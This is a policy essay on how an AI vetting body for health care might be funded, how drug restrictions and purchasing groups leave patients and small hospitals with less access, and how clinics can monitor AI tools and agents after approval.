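A vetting body for AI could get its money from the organizations that use its reviews, the vendors it reviews, a government, or insurers. The table compares the likely effects.

| Who pays | Existing example | Likely bias | Effect on small organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | State Medicaid agencies' pooled drug reviews | Topics that matter most to the members paying most | They have to find the money for dues |
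| Vendors | GPO fees; CHAI's revenue-sharing | Leniency toward companies that pay | Nothing to pay at first, but vendors may raise prices to cover the fees |
| Government | NICE in England | The priorities of the current government | Free while the funding lasts |
| Insurers | PBMs | Products that reduce the insurer's costs | Free or cheap, perhaps with conditions on payment |

Members have the most to gain from an honest review. If 200 clinics split the cost of ten AI product reviews a year at $60,000 per review, each would pay $3,000 a year, far less than the cost of a single review. But a clinic could let the other 199 pay and then ask a neighbor for the results. Keeping the reviews secret to prevent this would shut out clinics that can't afford to join.

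Copying the GPOs' percentage fee would raise far too little. If each of those 200 clinics spends $20,000 a year on AI, a 3% fee brings in $120,000, enough for two reviews. Covering all ten would take a 15% fee, and the body would depend heavily on its members buying more AI. It would earn nothing by telling a clinic that it doesn't need a product, which may often be its most useful advice. A body that took a share of health care sales would also need legal advice on whether the anti-kickback law applies and how to meet the safe harbor's terms. The law wouldn't generally apply to a school district's purchases, so schools would need to write the same disclosure duties into their contracts.

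A flat charge for each test is safer, provided that vendors pay it in advance and the body publishes the results whether they are good or bad. But vendors can decline to be tested, as most of those invited to the English eye-screening study did, and a charge of $60,000 would take all the revenue of a startup that sells to 30 clinics at $2,000 each. Lower charges for small vendors would help, though members would have to pay more. The body also needs to limit how much of its income comes from any one company. If the main supplier of health record software paid 40% of its budget, the reviewers would know that a bad review might lose them that money, even with a flat charge.

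Government funding would be the most help to organizations that can't pay, and it removes the need to keep reviews private. In the United States, though, HHS leaders ruled out paying for assurance labs in 2025, and CHAI fell from favor within a year of the change of administration, which shows the risk of depending on federal support. States and large cities are more plausible funders, particularly for tools that their own clinics, schools and offices use.

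Insurers have the money to fund reviews and would benefit from AI that catches disease early. They would be poor judges of note-taking software that helps doctors bill more completely, because insurers pay the bills. They might also tie payment for a scan to using the AI tool they prefer, which would leave clinics with less choice. If insurers contribute, they should pay into a common fund and have no vote on individual products.

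Mixed funding is probably the most practical. Members would pay dues based on their size and choose which products to review, vendors would pay a flat fee for testing, and public or charitable grants would cover clinics that can't afford the dues. Each review would state how much the vendor had paid the reviewer that year. Small members would need reserved seats, or the largest would probably choose most of the products.

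## Who is left without access

A vetting body can have honest reviewers and sound funding and still leave people out. Some patients can't get a drug because their health plan restricts it. Some hospitals and clinics get little from an intermediary because they are too small to use its best contracts or pay for its reviews. Researchers have studied the problem for patients for decades, mostly by looking at prior authorization, which requires a doctor to get the insurer's approval before the plan will pay for a drug. They have much less evidence about the problem for small hospitals and clinics.

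### When approval rules interrupt treatment

The clearest evidence of harm comes from Ontario. Patients who receive a stent, a small tube that doctors place in a blocked heart artery, need clopidogrel right away to help prevent clots. Until September 2003, the province required prior authorization before it would pay for the drug. It then let doctors prescribe clopidogrel for a limited list of conditions without asking first. Among patients aged 65 and over who received stents after heart attacks between April 2000 and March 2005, 11% filled a prescription immediately after leaving the hospital under the old rule and 64% did under the new one, according to NEJM Clinician.

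*Cardiovascular outcomes after a change in prescription policy* reports that the median wait for the drug fell from nine days, a long time for a patient with a new stent, to none. The share of patients who died, had another heart attack or needed another procedure on their heart arteries within a year fell from 15% to 11%. Major bleeding, the main risk of the drug, did not increase. Other care for heart attacks may also have improved over those five years, so the rule probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

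Maine's Medicaid program introduced prior authorization for several newer antipsychotic drugs in July 2003. Stephen Soumerai and colleagues found in *Medicaid Prescription Drug Policies and Medication Access and Continuity* that patients with schizophrenia then had a 29% greater risk of a break in treatment, while the state saved nothing. Eli Lilly, which makes one of the restricted drugs, helped fund the study, according to Harvard Medical School's *Restrictive drug policies often cause schizophrenic patients to discontinue medication* (2008), as did a federal research agency.

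A later study, *Association Between Prior Authorization for Medications and Health Service Use* (2011), found a similar pattern in bipolar disorder. It compares 946 Maine patients who started treatment under the rule with 1,014 who started a year earlier. About 40% of those under the rule stopped their medication for more than 30 days, against 32% of the earlier group. Among those who stopped, patients who had rarely used a community mental health center made more emergency room visits than similar patients the year before, while regular users of the centers made fewer mental health visits. The researchers detected no effect on hospital stays, but eight months of data were too few to rule one out. For patients who rarely used the centers, the plausible effect ranged from a 7% lower risk of a hospital stay to a 69% higher one.

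Much larger studies can still be hard to interpret. *Formulary Restrictions and Stroke Risk in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* looks at Medicare patients with an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Those whose drug plans restricted newer blood thinners had about a 10% higher risk of death, stroke or a related event. But 30.2% of them used the drugs, compared with 32.2% of patients in other plans. Even if the drugs prevented all of these events, that gap in use would raise the risk by only about 3%. Starting the drugs later or taking them less consistently could add a little, but the patients in restrictive plans were probably also sicker or poorer to begin with.

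*Adverse effects of health plan prior authorization on clinical effectiveness* (2025) reviews 25 studies, which link prior authorization to worsening disease, preventable hospital admissions and longer stays. The review looked specifically for harm, so it can't show how often restrictions are harmless. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Researchers Find Measurable Patient Harm Linked to Prior Authorization* (2025) adds that most of the studies were fairly small and looked back at past cases.

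### What restrictions save

Restrictions can also save money without measurable harm. When Tennessee's Medicaid program required prior authorization for brand-name anti-inflammatory painkillers, its spending on that type of drug fell by 53%, and researchers found no rise in other medical costs. Georgia's program had similar results. Many of these painkillers work in much the same way, so a patient who couldn't get one could take another. Antipsychotics are harder to swap because patients respond to them so differently. Medical costs are a crude measure of harm, though, since someone whose knee hurts more may never see a doctor about it.

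The best-designed study of savings is *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024). Medicare often assigns a drug plan at random to people with low incomes who don't choose one, so the study could compare similar people who faced different restrictions on the same drug. Prior authorization cut the use of a restricted drug by 26.9%. About half of the patients it deterred took a related drug, and the other half took none. The rules saved about $96 per person a year, or 3.6% of drug spending, and cost about $10 in paperwork.

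Whether the savings were worth it depends on which patients gave up. Brot and colleagues estimated what the missing drugs were worth to patients from how people respond to prices. If the paperwork put off only the patients who valued the drugs least, they lost about $56 a year, and the restrictions were worthwhile. If it put off patients at random, they lost about $207, and the restrictions did more harm than good. The data on patients' health were too imprecise to rule out either serious harm or a real benefit.

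Prior authorization can keep drugs from patients who qualify for them. Some Pennsylvania Medicaid plans required it for attention deficit drugs, but only for children on one side of an age limit. Children just above and below the limit are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their prescriptions is mostly the effect of the rule. In *Managing Drug Use Through Administrative Burden*, Alpert and Sun (2025) found that the rule cut use by 14.7% and spending by 13.7%. They used the plans' approval criteria, obtained through public records requests, to identify children who should have qualified. Those children also got fewer prescriptions, and the hassle of applying explained more of the total drop than the criteria did.

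Ontario kept its criteria for clopidogrel but dropped the application requirement, which seems the better model for an AI vetting body. The body could publish the conditions for using a product, such as having a doctor on call to check the results, and let each clinic confirm that it meets them. Brot and colleagues found that extending prior authorization to every unrestricted drug would cost more in paperwork than it saved. Requiring an application for every scheduling tool would probably have the same result.

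### Who gets an exception

Exceptions matter more as insurers restrict more drugs. Outside the drug classes that Medicare specially protects, the share of drugs that Medicare plans restricted or left out rose from 31.9% in 2011 to 44.4% in 2020, according to the USC Schaeffer Center. *Brand-name drug denials surge*, published by Becker's, describes a July 2026 JAMA study of first attempts to fill prescriptions for brand-name drugs with no generic version. Insurers rejected 24.3% of these attempts in 2018 and 40.7% in 2024.

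InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurance Denials For Brand-Name Prescription Drugs Rose Sharply From 2018 To 2024* reports that 39% of the rejected patients got the drug within 90 days, 13% got another of the same type, and nearly half got neither. Some of those who got neither may have switched to a different kind of drug or decided they didn't need one. Insurers rejected 85% of first prescriptions for the new weight-loss drugs, so fast-growing demand for them may explain part of the rise in denials.

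In Medicare's drug program, a rejection at the pharmacy counter doesn't count as a denial. The pharmacy has to give the patient a notice explaining how to ask the plan for a decision. To get an exception, the patient needs a statement from their doctor that the covered drugs would work less well or have adverse effects. According to CMS's *Exceptions*, the plan then has 72 hours to decide, or 24 hours if the request is urgent. That period starts only when the plan receives the statement, so any delay by the doctor lengthens the wait. A patient who is refused can appeal through four levels, beginning with the plan that refused.

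Appeals often succeed, but few people file them. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Part D Beneficiaries Face Avoidable Extra Steps* (2019) found that plans fully or partly reversed 73% of the drug denials that patients appealed in 2017. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that 73% of all denials were wrong. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, patients and providers appealed only 1% of denials of care or payment between 2014 and 2016, and insurers reversed 75% of those. Out of 1,000 denials, about 10 were appealed and seven or eight were reversed. If one in ten of the other 990 was wrong, patients or providers went without care or payment they should have had in 99 cases.

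More recent figures show a similar problem in care after a hospital stay. Healthcare Dive reported in 2026 that Medicare Advantage members appealed fewer than a fifth of denied requests for skilled nursing care, and that insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

Getting an exception takes staff as well as persistence. Brot and colleagues cite a 2009 estimate that prior authorization took 20.4 hours of work per physician each week, and a 2017 survey in which 34% of physicians had at least one employee who worked only on prior authorization. A clinic with one doctor and one nurse can't spare anyone for that. Alpert and Sun found that doctors with more patients under prior authorization made larger cuts in their prescriptions to those patients, which suggests that the burden adds up across patients.

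When a clinic can't do the prior authorization paperwork, the patient may have to. epocrates' *When patients step in on prior authorization, care delays rise* (2026) describes a survey of 997 adults in which those who handled the process themselves reported more delays and denials. Some of them may have stepped in because the request had already run into problems. Even so, patients of the smallest practices probably have the least help requesting an exception, so the same restriction can be much stricter for them in practice.

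### Why small hospitals get less from a purchasing organization

A small hospital that joins a GPO gets the same contracts as a large one, but it may not qualify for the same price. Suppose a supplier sells sets of intravenous tubing for $5 each to hospitals that spend less than $50,000 a year, and for $4 to those that spend more than $500,000. A large hospital that uses 200,000 sets a year pays $4 each, while a small one that uses 6,000 pays $5, or 25% more, even if it is a loyal customer. If the GPO counted 30 such small hospitals as a single buyer, they would together spend $720,000 a year at the lower price and qualify for it, and each would save $6,000 a year.

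A discount for buying a set share of supplies from one company is fairer to small hospitals than one for buying a set quantity. A hospital that uses 6,000 tubing sets can meet an 80% commitment by buying 4,800, just as a large one can by buying 160,000. But someone must track the percentage, find out which items are on contract, check invoices against the contract and persuade nurses to change brands. A large hospital has a purchasing department to do this, while at a small one it may fall to the pharmacist, and saving $6,000 on tubing may not justify the hours.

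The services that come with the contracts may not make up for this. *GAO Weighs in on Group Purchasing Organizations' Value to Hospitals* (2010) describes a national survey of hospital purchasing executives, most of whom thought GPOs lowered their costs. Their biggest complaint was about the GPOs' ancillary services. Unlike a large system, a 20-bed hospital usually can't do its own product review when the GPO's is weak.

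Federal law also bars some hospitals from buying outpatient drugs through a GPO, though they can still use one for inpatient drugs. The ban is a condition of the 340B program, which requires manufacturers to sell outpatient drugs at a discount to hospitals and clinics that serve many low-income patients. The ban applies to general hospitals that qualify because of their low-income patients, and to children's and freestanding cancer hospitals. Critical access hospitals are exempt.

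The 340B discount usually saves a hospital more than GPO pricing would, so the GPO ban doesn't necessarily leave it worse off. The ban does complicate purchasing, because a hospital may have to buy the same drug through different accounts depending on whether the patient is in the emergency room or has been admitted, and some outpatients don't qualify for the discount. The program also has its own purchasing agent, the prime vendor, which negotiates prices below the legal maximum. The ban covers only drugs, so a 340B hospital can still buy AI through a GPO.

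### AI at small hospitals in 2025 and 2026

Rural and independent hospitals trail members of large systems in using AI, though critical access hospitals clearly lag only in predictive AI. Hospitals without a tool sometimes miss very little, as with the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Generative AI may have reached the smallest hospitals faster than predictive AI did because it increasingly comes with their health record software, so they don't have to connect a separate product. But if the record company's product is poor or expensive, a small hospital may have no staff who can install a competitor's.

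Fixed charges also make AI more expensive for small buyers. Suppose a company that sells software for reading X-rays requires a minimum contract of $40,000 a year, which covers up to 20,000 scans. A hospital that does 20,000 scans pays $2 for each, but one that does 2,000 pays $20 for each and saves a tenth as much of its radiologists' time. An intermediary could negotiate a single minimum for ten of the smaller hospitals together, as a GPO could with the tubing.

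Small practices say the costs are hard to justify. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses before federal agencies, held a roundtable on AI in January 2026 with more than 70 participants. In its letter to HHS, the office reports that small hospitals and clinics often lack the governance, legal and technical staff to assess vendors' claims or negotiate contracts (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026). One participant said that note-taking software saved 20 minutes of paperwork for each new patient and 10 for each returning one. At that rate, a clinic that sees three new and 15 returning patients a day would save three and a half hours. But insurers generally pay for visits, so the clinic earns more only if it fills those hours with more patients. A clinic in a shrinking town may not be able to, though the software would still shorten its doctor's workday.

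Medicaid cuts are making the choice harder. Bruce (2026), in *HR 1 is changing how health systems buy AI*, reports that health systems are holding AI purchases to a much higher standard as the cuts in the 2025 federal budget law approach in 2027. The leaders in the article include executives from Mount Sinai in New York and HonorHealth in Arizona, both much larger than a rural hospital. Higher standards could help these systems if they stop buying tools that don't work, but a small hospital may respond to the same pressure by using whatever AI its electronic health record vendor includes for free.

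The Rural Health Transformation Program, which the same law created, pushes in the opposite direction. Panich (2026), in *A Rural Hospital's First AI Project Should Be Simple*, reports that the federal government will give states $10 billion a year from 2026 to 2030. Each state must spend its annual award by the end of the following fiscal year, and any money it hasn't committed by then goes to other states. Many state plans measure success by how many facilities adopt AI, which gives those states little reason to wait for a review. Fewer plans track what happens after adoption.

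Panich is chief medical officer of Penguin Ai, which sells AI to health care organizations and so has an interest in what rural hospitals spend, but the advice to them is sensible. Panich suggests starting with a tool that staff can check during an ordinary day, such as software that condenses a 45-page discharge summary into the few items a doctor has to act on. More than 40% of rural hospitals lose money, and a failed first project would use up money they can't spare and make clinicians less willing to try the next tool.

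State plans also include AI for prior authorization, which could help small practices that have nobody to fill in the forms. If much of insurers' savings comes from the hassle of applying, as it did in Pennsylvania, insurers may respond to easier applications by tightening their criteria. That might still be an improvement, since criteria have at least some connection to whether a patient needs the drug.

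### Whether certification would widen the gap

Certification is a proportionally larger burden for small organizations. Suppose a hospital with 40 employees spends 150 hours preparing its policies, training records and list of AI tools. That is about 0.2% of its staff's working year. A hospital with 4,000 employees could spend ten times as long and use only 0.02%. Hospitals may also find it hard to go without certification. The SBA Office of Advocacy asks HHS to consider legal protection for health systems that use AI tools meeting recognized national standards. If that protection depended on a certificate, a hospital that couldn't afford one would face greater legal risk than a certified hospital using the same tool.

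Testing fees are also hardest on small vendors. A startup may be more willing than a large company to build something for a clinic with old equipment and few patients, so expensive tests could leave small hospitals and clinics with fewer products designed for them.

One argument for vetting is that unvetted tools do more harm in small facilities than in large ones. A large hospital has specialists who may notice that the software keeps missing the same kind of fracture, whereas at a small clinic the software's reading may be the only one that night. False alarms also burden a small team more. Participants in the SBA roundtable said that AI diagnostic tools perform worse for older patients because of gaps in the training data, and rural populations tend to be older.

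In a letter, the SBA Office of Advocacy supports certification, even though its job is to protect small businesses from unnecessary burdens. It argues that programs backed by clear federal expectations would let small health systems rely on others' work instead of validating every tool themselves, and that without such programs, adoption depends on expertise and bargaining power that small hospitals don't have. The letter includes no estimate of what certification would cost, and its proposals are untested.

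The two sides are partly talking about different certificates. Certifying a product saves the clinic work, while certifying the clinic itself adds work. A vetting body that wants to reach small organizations should spend most of its effort and money on certifying products, and charge small vendors less. It could give small users a short list of duties and make certification optional for them.

### Ways to include small organizations

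Sliding fees are the simplest remedy. In the earlier example, 200 clinics shared the $600,000 cost of ten reviews by paying $3,000 each. Charging 150 small members $1,000 and 50 larger ones $9,000 would raise the same total. The larger members would still pay far less than the $60,000 cost of a single review. They could leave if they thought the price unfair, so the body would have to review some products that mainly interest them. Lower fees won't help a clinic where nobody has time to read the reviews.

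Small organizations need people to set up and test AI tools. Fifteen hospitals could split the cost of one analyst at $150,000 a year, or $10,000 each, and each would get about three weeks of the analyst's time. This should be enough to set up one new AI tool, run it with its alerts hidden and adjust the threshold. The analyst couldn't handle 15 installations in the same month, so the hospitals would have to take turns. The closest evidence that sharing works is that health systems test AI at a higher rate, though they also have more money.

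Larger hospitals could also mentor smaller ones. Participants in the SBA roundtable asked for forums where hospitals can share their experience of AI tools, and for model datasets that small clinics could use to test diagnostic software. A mentor that has installed a product can say how long it took, which settings caused trouble and whether the vendor responds to requests for help. But its advice will reflect its own staffing, and if it sells AI itself, it has a conflict of interest. The most useful mentor for a 20-bed hospital may be a 40-bed one that installed the same tool last year. A vetting body could pay that hospital for its time.

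Reviews also need time limits, especially while states have to spend the rural health money quickly. If an AI review takes three to six months, as a drug review does at Cleveland Clinic, it could use up much of the time a state has to choose, buy and install a product. A vetting body could avoid much of this delay by reviewing common products for charting, coding, referrals and prior authorization before any member asks.

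A Medicare plan that misses the 72-hour limit must send the case to an independent reviewer, which keeps it from sitting on a request. But HHS OIG warned that short deadlines can also lead to denials, because a plan may refuse a request if the doctor's evidence hasn't arrived in time. An AI vetting body should therefore decide in advance what happens when it misses its own deadline. It could let members start using a low-risk tool, such as appointment scheduling, and send in their results. But it could list software that reads scans without a doctor as "not yet reviewed" and say what evidence is missing, so that clinics don't mistake a delay for a rejection and the vendor knows what to send.

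## Checking products after they have been approved

A formulary committee votes on a drug before many of its own patients have taken it. The trials may have covered healthier people than those on its wards, and doctors may later prescribe the drug in ways no trial studied. Good committees therefore keep checking after the vote. AI needs the same follow-up, and a small clinic will find it harder to do.

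### What a committee does after the vote

A drug-use evaluation is a review of how a hospital's doctors prescribe a drug. Suppose the county hospital had listed the invented diabetes pill, but only for patients with normal kidney function who have monthly potassium tests. Six months later, a pharmacist checks the charts of the first 30 patients for both conditions. Nine have reduced kidney function, and 14 have missed at least one test. The review shows that doctors aren't following the restriction, though it can't show whether the pill works. The committee could have the ordering software request the test automatically, or let only the diabetes clinic prescribe the pill. The pharmacist would repeat the check a few months later.

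A committee that counts requests for unlisted drugs should also read the reasons for them. If the reason given in 15 of 20 requests for a blood pressure drug is that the listed one gave the patient a cough, the committee should probably list an alternative. Requests that give no reason may reflect doctors' habits or a sales campaign.

Recalls require less judgment than new safety warnings. A manufacturer that finds a bad batch identifies it by lot number, so a pharmacist can set aside the matching boxes and, if the defect is serious, trace the patients who received the drug. A safety warning usually applies to every box, so the committee must decide whether to just inform doctors, require a test, restrict the drug or remove it. Committees also remove drugs for reasons other than safety, such as a cheaper equivalent or a lack of orders.

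In May 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic pooled 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Avandia, and found that patients taking it had 43% higher odds of a heart attack. The FDA issued a safety alert the same day. In October, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large hospital system with one national formulary, removed rosiglitazone from that formulary, nearly three years before the FDA restricted the drug nationally. Prescriptions fell steeply across the country after the alert, so it's hard to say how much of the drop among veterans the VA's decision caused.

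A later re-examination of a large trial found no higher risk of heart attack with rosiglitazone than with standard diabetes drugs, and the FDA lifted most of its restrictions in November 2013. The VA's decision still looks reasonable, because veterans could take the closely related pioglitazone and would lose little if the warning proved wrong. Replacement products need monitoring too, since pioglitazone received its own warning, about bladder cancer, in 2011.

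### What purchasing organizations know about quality

A committee can act on a quality problem only if it hears about it. A Senate inquiry raises doubts about how much GPOs know about quality problems with generic drugs, even though the GPO that negotiated the contract is an obvious source for a committee.

The inquiry concerns drugs from foreign factories whose products the FDA has banned from import because of poor manufacturing conditions. The agency sometimes exempts drugs from a ban to prevent a shortage. The Senate Special Committee on Aging, drawing on press reports, said the agency had exempted more than 150 drugs and ingredients since 2013. On October 28, 2025, the committee's chairman and ranking member asked Vizient, Premier and HealthTrust whether they were buying any of these drugs, when they had learned of the quality problems, and whether they gave hospitals information on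 quality. All three replied. Premier (2025) announced that it had also sent recommendations on preventing shortages, but the announcement didn't include its answers.

The senators wrote again on May 14, 2026, after a first round of replies that they called detailed (Senate Special Committee on Aging, 2026). They still asked each company whether it tests the quality of drugs itself, and what it learns from testing by the FDA or independent laboratories. They asked whether the FDA tells the company when a factory that makes one of its contracted drugs receives a Form 483, the list of problems that inspectors found. They also asked whether manufacturers must report such problems to GPOs, how quickly, and how hospitals find out. The companies had until June 15 to reply, and no answers appear to be public.

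The letters acknowledge that GPOs have difficulty judging suppliers, partly because the FDA doesn't share enough information quickly. The committee argues that these delays have already harmed patients. *Chairman Rick Scott, Ranking Member Kirsten Gillibrand Press Nation's Largest Pharmaceutical Distributors* describes a blood pressure drug found in 2021 to contain nitrosamines, which probably cause cancer. The committee traces the contamination to a Chinese ingredient maker operating under an exemption, and says the drug reached patients before a recall because inspection findings were shared too slowly. It also reports that the largest distributors admitted buying from exempted factories.

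GPOs' descriptions of their role leave it unclear who should check products after a contract is signed. In comments on a drug shortage bill, Premier (2024) thanked senators for recognizing the part GPOs play in "vetting quality manufacturers". In testimony to a House committee, Ebert (2023), who then led the GPOs' trade association, stressed that GPOs never own the products and that members make the purchases. Both descriptions can be accurate, but if a factory fails an inspection in the second year of a three-year contract, the GPO has already vetted the manufacturer and the hospital already has the products. It's unclear whose job it is to connect the failed inspection to the products in the hospital.

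GPOs could use the annual fee statements they send customers, which show roughly who buys from whom, to send warnings to the right hospitals. This wouldn't help hospitals that buy outside the GPO. In a similar letter, the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026) asked the distributor Cardinal Health how it would warn those customers.

A warning also has to lead to action. In a question included in *Responses to Questions for the Record for Dr. Wosińska* (Wosińska, 2025), Senator Kirsten Gillibrand refers to Wosińska's argument that transparency will achieve little if hospitals have no reason to act on what they learn. A hospital that would switch suppliers to save $5,000 won't necessarily switch back because of a poor inspection report.

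### Why an AI system is harder to follow

Between 1999 and 2013, the evidence about the drug rosiglitazone changed, but the drug itself did not. An AI system can itself get worse, even if no one has learned anything new about it.

Patients or their records may change after a product is approved. The COVID-19 tool whose accuracy shifted while it was in use is one measured example. Suppose a hospital buys a new laboratory analyzer that reports a blood test in different units. A model that reads the result may then receive a number ten times too high, without an error message. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) separates changes like this from concept drift, in which the same inputs come to predict a different outcome. For instance, if a hospital starts treating suspected sepsis an hour earlier, patients with the same vital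 signs do better than before, and a model trained on older records will overstate their risk.

Vendors also change their products, and according to the guide, they update AI more often than ordinary software. An update may retrain the model or reset the security settings to their defaults. Hospitals that take an inventory of their AI often discover that an update added AI to a medical device, or that the record system switched on a new AI feature, without any review.

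The way staff use a tool can also change. A doctor who corrected every draft note in March may be signing them unread by September. Corrections would then fall, and the clinic could easily mistake that for an improvement in the software. Other staff stop using a tool, as some practices did in the British stethoscope trial. Drug-use evaluations deal with a similar problem when doctors begin prescribing a drug for new purposes, but a prescription leaves a record of what the doctor ordered, while a clinician who glances at a risk score and ignores it usually leaves no record.

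### How many hospitals monitor, and what it costs

In the 2024 AHA survey that Chang and colleagues analyzed, roughly four in five hospitals using predictive AI reported evaluating or monitoring at least some of their models after launch. That measure is generous, since a hospital that checked one model once could truthfully say yes. Independent hospitals test their models less and probably monitor them less too.

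Monitoring can cost millions of dollars a year, as it did at the hospital that helped turn CHAI away from testing labs. A clinic can use a far simpler process. If the person in charge of a tool spends three hours a month on it, at $60 an hour, that costs $2,160 a year. If 200 clinics share two analysts, at $150,000 a year each, to combine their results and handle incidents, each clinic pays another $1,500. Monitoring one tool then costs a clinic $3,660 a year, and monitoring three costs $7,980 because the $1,500 covers all of them.

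These figures are illustrative, but they show why a small clinic should be slow to add tools. A clinic that spends $20,000 a year on AI would spend another 40%, or $8,000, to monitor three products. Monitoring a tool that saves an hour a month costs nearly as much as monitoring one that saves an hour a day, so the clinic should drop the first.

### A procedure that one person can run

The Oklahoma clinic could manage the following:

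1. List every AI tool in use, with its version, its purpose, the vendor's contact and the date of the last change.
2. Name one person responsible for each tool, and a deputy.
3. Choose two or three measures that take minutes to collect.
4. Decide in advance which results mean investigating and which mean switching the tool off.
5. Send the monthly results, and any incident on the day it happens, to the vetting body.

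The Joint Commission already expects some type of registry for its certification, so a clinic that keeps one now will have less to do if it seeks the certificate later. The clinic should begin the registry with equipment it already owns, because updates can add AI features. It can leave out anything that doesn't affect care or patients' records.

The American Medical Association's eight steps for governing AI begin with executive accountability, which suits a health system. In a clinic, the best person to watch the ultrasound software is probably the nurse who does the scans, and the nurse needs authority to stop using it without calling a meeting. According to Healthcare Dive, many providers say they are unaware of their organization's AI policies, so a card taped to the machine may help more than a policy in a binder.

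The measures below are examples for three tools. The sepsis figures use the alert from the earlier comparison of two hospitals. At the small hospital, it went off 114 times a year, or nine or ten times a month.

| Tool | Monthly measure | Investigate | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Number of alerts; share of patients with all the inputs the model needs | 18 alerts or more, or two or fewer | A required blood test stops reaching the model |
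| Note-taking software | Errors in ten notes that a second person checks against the recording | One wrong drug, dose or allergy | Two such errors in one month |
| AI ultrasound | Software's estimate against the cardiologist's, for every patient referred | One large disagreement | Two large disagreements in the same direction within three months |

If alerts arrive at random at the usual rate, these limits would make the hospital investigate without cause about once every six years. They would quickly reveal a broken connection or a bad update, but not a drop from catching 80% of cases to 60%, since that would reduce the yearly number of alerts only from 114 to 110. A single small hospital has too few cases to detect such a drop, which is one reason to send results to a central body. The ultrasound measure also misses patients whom the software wrongly cleared, because the cardiologist never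 sees them. The clinic could send a few of the scans the software cleared for a second reading each month.

An organization can switch off an AI system in stages. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends slowing the system down first, then restricting its inputs and outputs and reducing what it can do, and finally shutting it down fully, with a plan for continuing care at each stage. The clinic could keep taking ultrasound images and ignore the software's estimate. A hospital could hide the sepsis alerts from nurses and go back to a paper checklist while the model runs in the background. Staff should practice with the checklist once a year, or they may forget how to use it.

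### Pooling incident reports

Suppose 200 clinics use the same ultrasound software, and 40 of them have installed an update. At one of the 40, a nurse notices that the software labeled a plainly weak heart normal. That clinic could put the error down to bad luck or a poor scan. But if the vetting body receives seven such reports in ten days, all from the 40 updated clinics, it has strong reason to suspect the update. If the update made no difference and all the clinics reported at the same rate, the chance that all seven came from those 40 would be about 1 in 78,000. Staff do look harder for mistakes after an update, so the true odds are less extreme, but the body should still warn all the clinics that day.

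To spot this pattern, the body needs the version number in every report, just as a drug recall needs the lot number. Reports should also include the date, what the software did, how someone noticed the problem, and whether a patient was harmed. The body can then use members' inventories to find every clinic with that version. It should warn these clinics and tell them whether to check recent patients, restrict the tool or stop using it, and when to expect more news.

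When reporting is voluntary, doctors report only a small share of the harm they see from drugs, and nurses who fear blame report less. Asking clinics for a short monthly report, even when nothing has gone wrong, helps the body tell those with no problems from those that have stopped looking. Too many warnings would cause the same problem as too many sepsis alerts, so minor faults can wait for a monthly bulletin.

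The body should also send safety warnings to clinics that aren't members. It may have to charge for its reviews, but withholding a warning about a dangerous update because a clinic hadn't paid its dues would be hard to defend.

### What the contract should require

A clinic can't check an update it doesn't know about. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide suggests contract terms for this, with example periods.

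| Event | Notice or deadline suggested in the guide |
|---|---|
| Ordinary update | 30 days before |
| Security patch | 72 hours before |
| Security incident | 24 to 48 hours |
| Vendor retires the product | At least 12 to 18 months before |

The guide also recommends that vendors supply release notes and their own test results, provide a test version before an update goes live, and help customers return to the old version if the new one is worse. Customers should have the right to delay or reject an update. Vendors should disclose changes to the model's design, its training data, and the outside companies they depend on. Disclosing changes in outside companies matters for note-taking software because the vendor may replace the underlying language model while the product's name and screen stay the same.

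A clinic without technical staff has nobody with time to act on 30 days' notice of an update. Notices should go to the vetting body, which could try the update at three or four volunteer sites and tell the other members whether to accept it or wait. Seventy-two hours is too short to test a security patch, so members should install it and then check the settings and the usual measures. The right to reject an update may be of little use if the vendor runs a single version for all its customers. Members would then need the right to leave without a penalty.

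The guide's list of clauses to negotiate includes the confidentiality of test results and performance metrics, which could get in the way of pooling. A vendor could use a broad version of that clause to stop a clinic from telling the vetting body that the software misses weak hearts. The guide says contracts must not limit reports of safety events to regulators. A shared contract should also protect reports to the vetting body and to other members.

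### Agents

AI agents make these checks more urgent, because an agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone looks. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) describes the principle the AMA adopted in October that an agent performing clinical functions must have evidence behind it and must keep performing well. The framework's four questions cover which tasks an agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. If an agent is permitted only while it performs well, a clinic that stops checking its performance has no basis for leaving it switched on.

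The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests treating agents as a new category of insider. Each agent should have its own identity, documented limits and a record of its normal behavior, so that staff can spot unusual activity. The council also suggests that AI in health care should recommend changes to medication rather than make them. A small clinic can apply much of this by giving the agent its own login, so that its actions don't appear in the records under a nurse's name. Each week, someone can then count the agent's actions and the number that staff had to reverse. If reversals rise above the agreed limit, the agent goes back to preparing actions for a person to approve.

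*Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that later in October the AMA set out how it thinks different parties should bear responsibility for decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI. A small clinic should settle who is responsible for what in its contract, before anything goes wrong. It can reasonably accept responsibility for reading the log and withdrawing the agent's permissions when the limit is passed, but it shouldn't accept responsibility for changes the vendor makes without notice.
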